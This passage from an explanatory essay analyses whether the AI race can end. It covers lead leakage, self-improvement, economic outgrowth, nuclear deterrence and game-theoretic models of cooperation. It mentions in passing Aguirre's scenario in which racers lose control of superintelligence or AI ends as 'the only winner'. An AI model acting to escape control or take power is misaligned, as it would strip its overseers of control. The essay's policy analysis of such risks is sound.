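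Arbel and Tokson discuss military AI and describe how a country could use it to win the race. The leader could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They call an unprovoked attack of this kind a moral abomination, which is a strong reason not to attack but doesn't make winning this way impossible. Their claim is therefore that only domination would end the race, and people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage could agree.

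Much of the competition has no end point even in this sense. The five races described in Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* include the use of AI in national security organisations and across the economy, which neither country could finish. The argument over whether the race can end is about the race to the frontier, and whether a lead there could ever be large and lasting enough for its holder to stop everyone else.

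### How fast a lead leaks away

Arbel and Tokson have good evidence that AI knowledge spreads quickly. Google published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the launch itself revealed the most valuable secret, that the approach worked. Companies can also copy rivals more directly. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

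Some technologies spread far more slowly. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and so has the maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only on the job, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and hiring. But the distinction isn't clean, because frontier AI runs on chips made with those same machines, and a company that knows a method but lacks the chips to use it hasn't caught up. So far, though, knowledge seems to have mattered more, since China's models have trailed by only months even though the country may be years behind in making chips.

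A leader can also prevent some leaks. Rivals can't train on a model's answers if its developer never releases it, and Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview that a company can withhold its best model from the public for months. Theft is harder to prevent. A trained model is a file, and Arbel and Tokson point out that it is stored in a private company's networked data centre, which is easier to break into than a government vault holding nuclear secrets. Anyone who steals the file gets the whole result of a training run at once.

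### How a constant lead can grow

If progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months behind the frontier will fall further behind in ability. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, close to its recent pace, a developer four months behind trails by 5 points. If AI speeds up research until the frontier rises by 30 points a year, a developer four months behind trails by 10 points.

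As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the leader's models could at first handle tasks twice as long as the follower's, and later four times as long. The last column assumes the follower stays five points behind instead of four months behind.

| Frontier's pace (points a year) | Gap if the follower stays four months behind | Leader's time horizon compared with the follower's | Lead if the follower stays 5 points behind |
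|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 points | 1.3 times | 12 months |
| 15 | 5 points | 2 times | 4 months |
| 30 | 10 points | 4 times | 2 months |
| 60 | 20 points | 16 times | 1 month |

A follower would stay four months behind if catching up always took the same time, for example because it had to build a data centre or repeat a long experiment. If it instead relied on copying the leader's latest public model, it would stay 5 points behind, and faster progress would shorten the lead in months. So faster progress helps the leader only if copying doesn't speed up as much as research does. The follower would have AI agents to help it copy, but they would be worse than the leader's, and some physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, would take both developers as long as before.

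Arbel and Tokson answer the argument from self-improvement by saying that a durable advantage would require exponential growth, whereas returns to research usually diminish. Their objection is stronger than they realise, because a constant lead in time widens in relative terms only if growth is faster than exponential, as the earlier example of hyperbolic growth showed. But they go too far when they say that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. A follower that entered the same loop four months later would remain four months behind until the leader slowed down.

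The leader would slow down at some point, and the gap would then shrink to less than two points (top row of the table), even though the follower would still be four months behind. Self-improvement would therefore give the leader a temporary advantage. Its size depends on chips, electricity and the strength of the research loop, which was probably still too weak in 2026 to sustain itself. China builds power stations much faster than the United States does, although Arbel and Tokson are wrong to say that it added more than the whole American grid in 2024.

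### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leader might use its window to get rich rather than to attack anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts from the idea that AGI and robots would let an economy turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He uses the same hyperbolic curve as in the example of recursive self-improvement, but for a whole economy:

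Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is initial output, t is time and k is a constant. On this curve the larger of two economies always grows faster. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, and the larger one is growing at 5% a year.

| Years from the start | Larger bloc's growth rate | Larger bloc's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% |
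| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 15 | 20% | 75% |
| 18 | 50% | 86% |
| 19.5 | 200% | 95% |

For the first decade hardly anyone would notice. By the end, the smaller bloc would be economically irrelevant, though nobody had fired a shot.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. To outgrow the others, a country would need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Leaving the world's supply chains would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if leaving cut a country's output to a third and its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months.

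Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries can imitate technologies the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. For instance, they would want to sell their AI's services to a German manufacturer, whose workers and machines would then build advanced robots in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is the most likely to make that effort, though a small group that had seized power in a coup might also do so. He also says that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

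A commenter on LessWrong, discussing the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that copying would nearly stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and so none could sell them or take them to a new job. That is plausible for a while, and it would make a head start of a few months matter much more than it does today. But if software stopped improving before the leader had built its new factories and robots, the followers could reach a similar level of AI while years of construction remained.

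A single company would start even further behind. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that had bought $1 trillion of it would overtake everyone else in nine months if its factories and robots could double themselves every month. He thinks monthly doubling is unlikely immediately after AGI, when he expects each doubling to take about a year. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, which would give its rivals and its government plenty of time to respond. He later added that faster doubling looked more plausible if AI had already rapidly improved itself.

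The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. That history is evidence that a big gap can open between countries that adopt a technology and countries that don't, but it is much weaker evidence that the first country to adopt it will stay ahead. Britain industrialised first, yet the American economy was larger by the end of the nineteenth century.

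Even an overwhelming economic lead could be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with only its own territory could never overtake one that had claimed the rest. He is unsure whether the leader could take all of it or whether each country would get a share in proportion to the size of its economy. This possibility is too remote to matter much to a government deciding policy in 2026.

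### What nuclear weapons protect

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner conquer a country that has nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of destruction. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

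To escape this, the leader would need either to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once or to stop all of them from arriving. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, without being able to rehearse. If the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each one, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one is enough to destroy a city. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by boat or lorry. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

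Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He regards such powers as fanciful, and assuming that AGI can do anything amounts to assuming that no defence would work. His argument about invasion is convincing, and it makes a decisive military advantage over China or the United States much less likely than supporters of racing assume.

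Nuclear deterrence does not cover everything the leader in an AI race could do. Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory but not its share of the world economy, as North Korea's poverty shows, so Davidson's peaceful route would remain open. They also don't protect countries that lack them. Companies have no nuclear weapons, so whether OpenAI could shut out Google depends on courts and governments. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that decisions depend on what national leaders believe AI can do, so a government that misjudged the situation might attack a rival to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

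### Winning, and then what?

Building AGI first does not stop anyone else from building it, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* He argues that a race can end in only four ways. In the first, the racers agree to stop, or someone forces them to. In the second, one of them builds AGI and uses it to stop the others. In the third, they destroy one another's ability to continue. In the fourth, several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time, and then either lose control of it or face each other with weapons far more dangerous than today's.

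Like Katzke and Futerman, Aguirre expects rival powers to try to steal or destroy a winning system, so he thinks a clean victory is nearly impossible. He concludes that without an agreement, the race will end in a catastrophic war or with AI as the only winner. This is too confident, because it assumes that governments would recognise the decisive moment and see it as a threat to their existence. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could still be safe from conquest after a rival builds AGI, which gives it less reason to attack.

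Even a winner that nobody attacked would have to decide what to do next. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race what the United States would do with a year's lead over China. It could hack or bomb Chinese laboratories, license its AGI to Beijing, or enjoy faster growth until China had its own. He doubts that American leaders would carry out the aggressive options, and if they wouldn't, he sees little point in coming first.

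The United States has been in this position before, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped build them, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the United States never did. This is only one case, and the Americans may have been unable to win such a war, since they had only about 50 bombs in 1948. AI could also offer less bloody ways to stop a rival, such as sabotaging its training runs. Still, the American monopoly lasted four years, much longer than any recent lead in AI, and it did not end the competition.

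Aguirre's list leaves out the possibility that progress stops first. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union, the United States, and a British-French partnership competed to build a supersonic airliner. The Soviet Union flew first, in December 1968, but its plane carried passengers for only about seven months. Congress stopped paying for the American plane in 1971. The British and French flew their Concorde until 2003, but it never earned back its development costs. Nobody won, and manufacturers went back to competing on fuel efficiency and comfort.

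AI could go the same way if each improvement came to cost more than it was worth. Followers would catch up once the leader stopped improving, and the companies would compete on price and reliability. Limits on chips and money make a slowdown around 2030 plausible if AGI hasn't arrived by then, though a new idea could start the race again. A slowdown that came only after AI had become very dangerous would be too late to prevent the harm.

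### Why an endless race is easier to slow down

If the race really has no end, actors have more reason to hold back. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4. Now suppose they play every year, and each holds back until the other races, after which it races forever. Let w be how much next year's score counts compared with this year's. An actor can then expect:

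hold back every year: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

race from now on: 4 + 2w + 2w² + … = 4 + 2w ÷ (1 − w)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if w is 1/2 or more. Cheating gains 1 point this year and loses 1 point in every later year. When w is 1/2, all the later years together count as much as this one, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

The threshold falls if racing is more dangerous. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's lower score of 1 for mutual racing, an actor that cheated would lose 2 points instead of 1 in every later year, so it would hold back if w was at least 1/3. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes a similar game in which a seller earns 3 from each honest sale, or 4 by cheating the buyer once and nothing after that. A seller who cheats loses 3 on every later sale, so the seller stays honest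 if w is at least 1/4.

A known last round undermines this cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after the final year, so both sides race in it. Each side knows this a year earlier, so neither has anything to lose by racing then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard theory therefore predicts no cooperation in a game with 15 known rounds. In experiments, though, people often cooperate early on and stop as the end approaches. Still, a government that was sure AGI would settle everything in 2029 would be in a game with a known last round, and it would have little reason to trust a rival's promise not to race in 2028.

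Usually nobody knows when the race will end, only that it might end for good in any given year. That chance lowers w, because an actor cares less about a future that may never arrive. If an actor values next year at 0.9 of this year, and the race has a 20% chance of ending each year, w falls to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), which is still high enough for cooperation to hold. Once the yearly chance passes about 44%, w drops below 1/2 and cooperation fails.

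This calculation ignores the prize for winning, which can undermine cooperation even more. Suppose each year brings only a 10% chance of a decisive finish, but the winner then gets an extra prize. Two actors that do the same thing are equally likely to win it, and a lone racer always wins it. With a prize of 50, holding back is worth 28.9 in total and cheating 28.2, so cooperation survives. With a prize of 100, holding back is worth 42.1 and cheating 43.8, so each actor does better by cheating. An actor that believes the prize is enormous may therefore break an agreement even if it thinks a decisive finish is unlikely.

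An uncertain end doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which players didn't know when their race would end, and many still chose unsafe development. They also simulated a population with four strategies. When selection strongly favoured successful players, the most common strategy depended on the maximum risk of a setback. At 10%, it was to always develop unsafely. At 60%, it was to start unsafely and then respond to the opponent, and only at 90% was it to start safely and then respond. Safe behaviour therefore depends on actors finding the race dangerous as well as long.

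The infinite race Huang describes would be the easiest kind to slow down, yet he wants nobody to slow down and told Axios that "Holding Anthropic back is not in the benefit of the United States". Arbel and Tokson also expect no final victory, but they more consistently conclude that the United States can adopt safety rules, enter agreements on military AI and move at a more measured pace.

### Seeing a cheat and surviving one

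Retaliation deters cheating only if the other side notices in time. If a lone racer could go undetected for n years, it would collect 4 points in each of them, and the condition for holding back would become:

wⁿ ≥ 1/2

With w at 0.72, an agreement survives if cheating stays hidden for two years, but not for three. The threat to race forever also makes false alarms very damaging. If there were a 10% chance each year that one side wrongly accused the other, the agreement would probably collapse within seven years. A workable deal would need milder penalties and a way to settle disputes.

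AI is hard to monitor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so an inspector who could tell them apart would learn a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance with separate hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets. This could help limit weapons, but it would do less to limit a race to automate research, where the dangerous system and the commercial product may be the same model.

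For an agreement to hold, the victim of cheating must also be able to recover. Suppose a year of racing alone gave a 50% chance of a lead so large that the rival could never retaliate, and the winner then got 4 points every year. An actor that values each year's points at 0.9 times the previous year's would expect 31 points from cheating and 30 from holding back. Short leads, fast copying and nuclear weapons all make recovery more likely, so the leaks that hurt a leader also make an agreement easier to keep. Rapid self-improvement would make recovery less likely, which is a reason to negotiate before it begins.

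The Cold War arms race met both conditions by its last decade. Satellites could count missile silos, and submarines ensured that a surprise attack could not destroy either side's entire arsenal. Aguirre credits the end of the build-up to a third factor, the discovery that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet so much that even an unanswered attack would ruin the attacker. The Soviet Union was also running out of money. Washington and Moscow later dismantled most of their warheads. But they never stopped competing, and the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.
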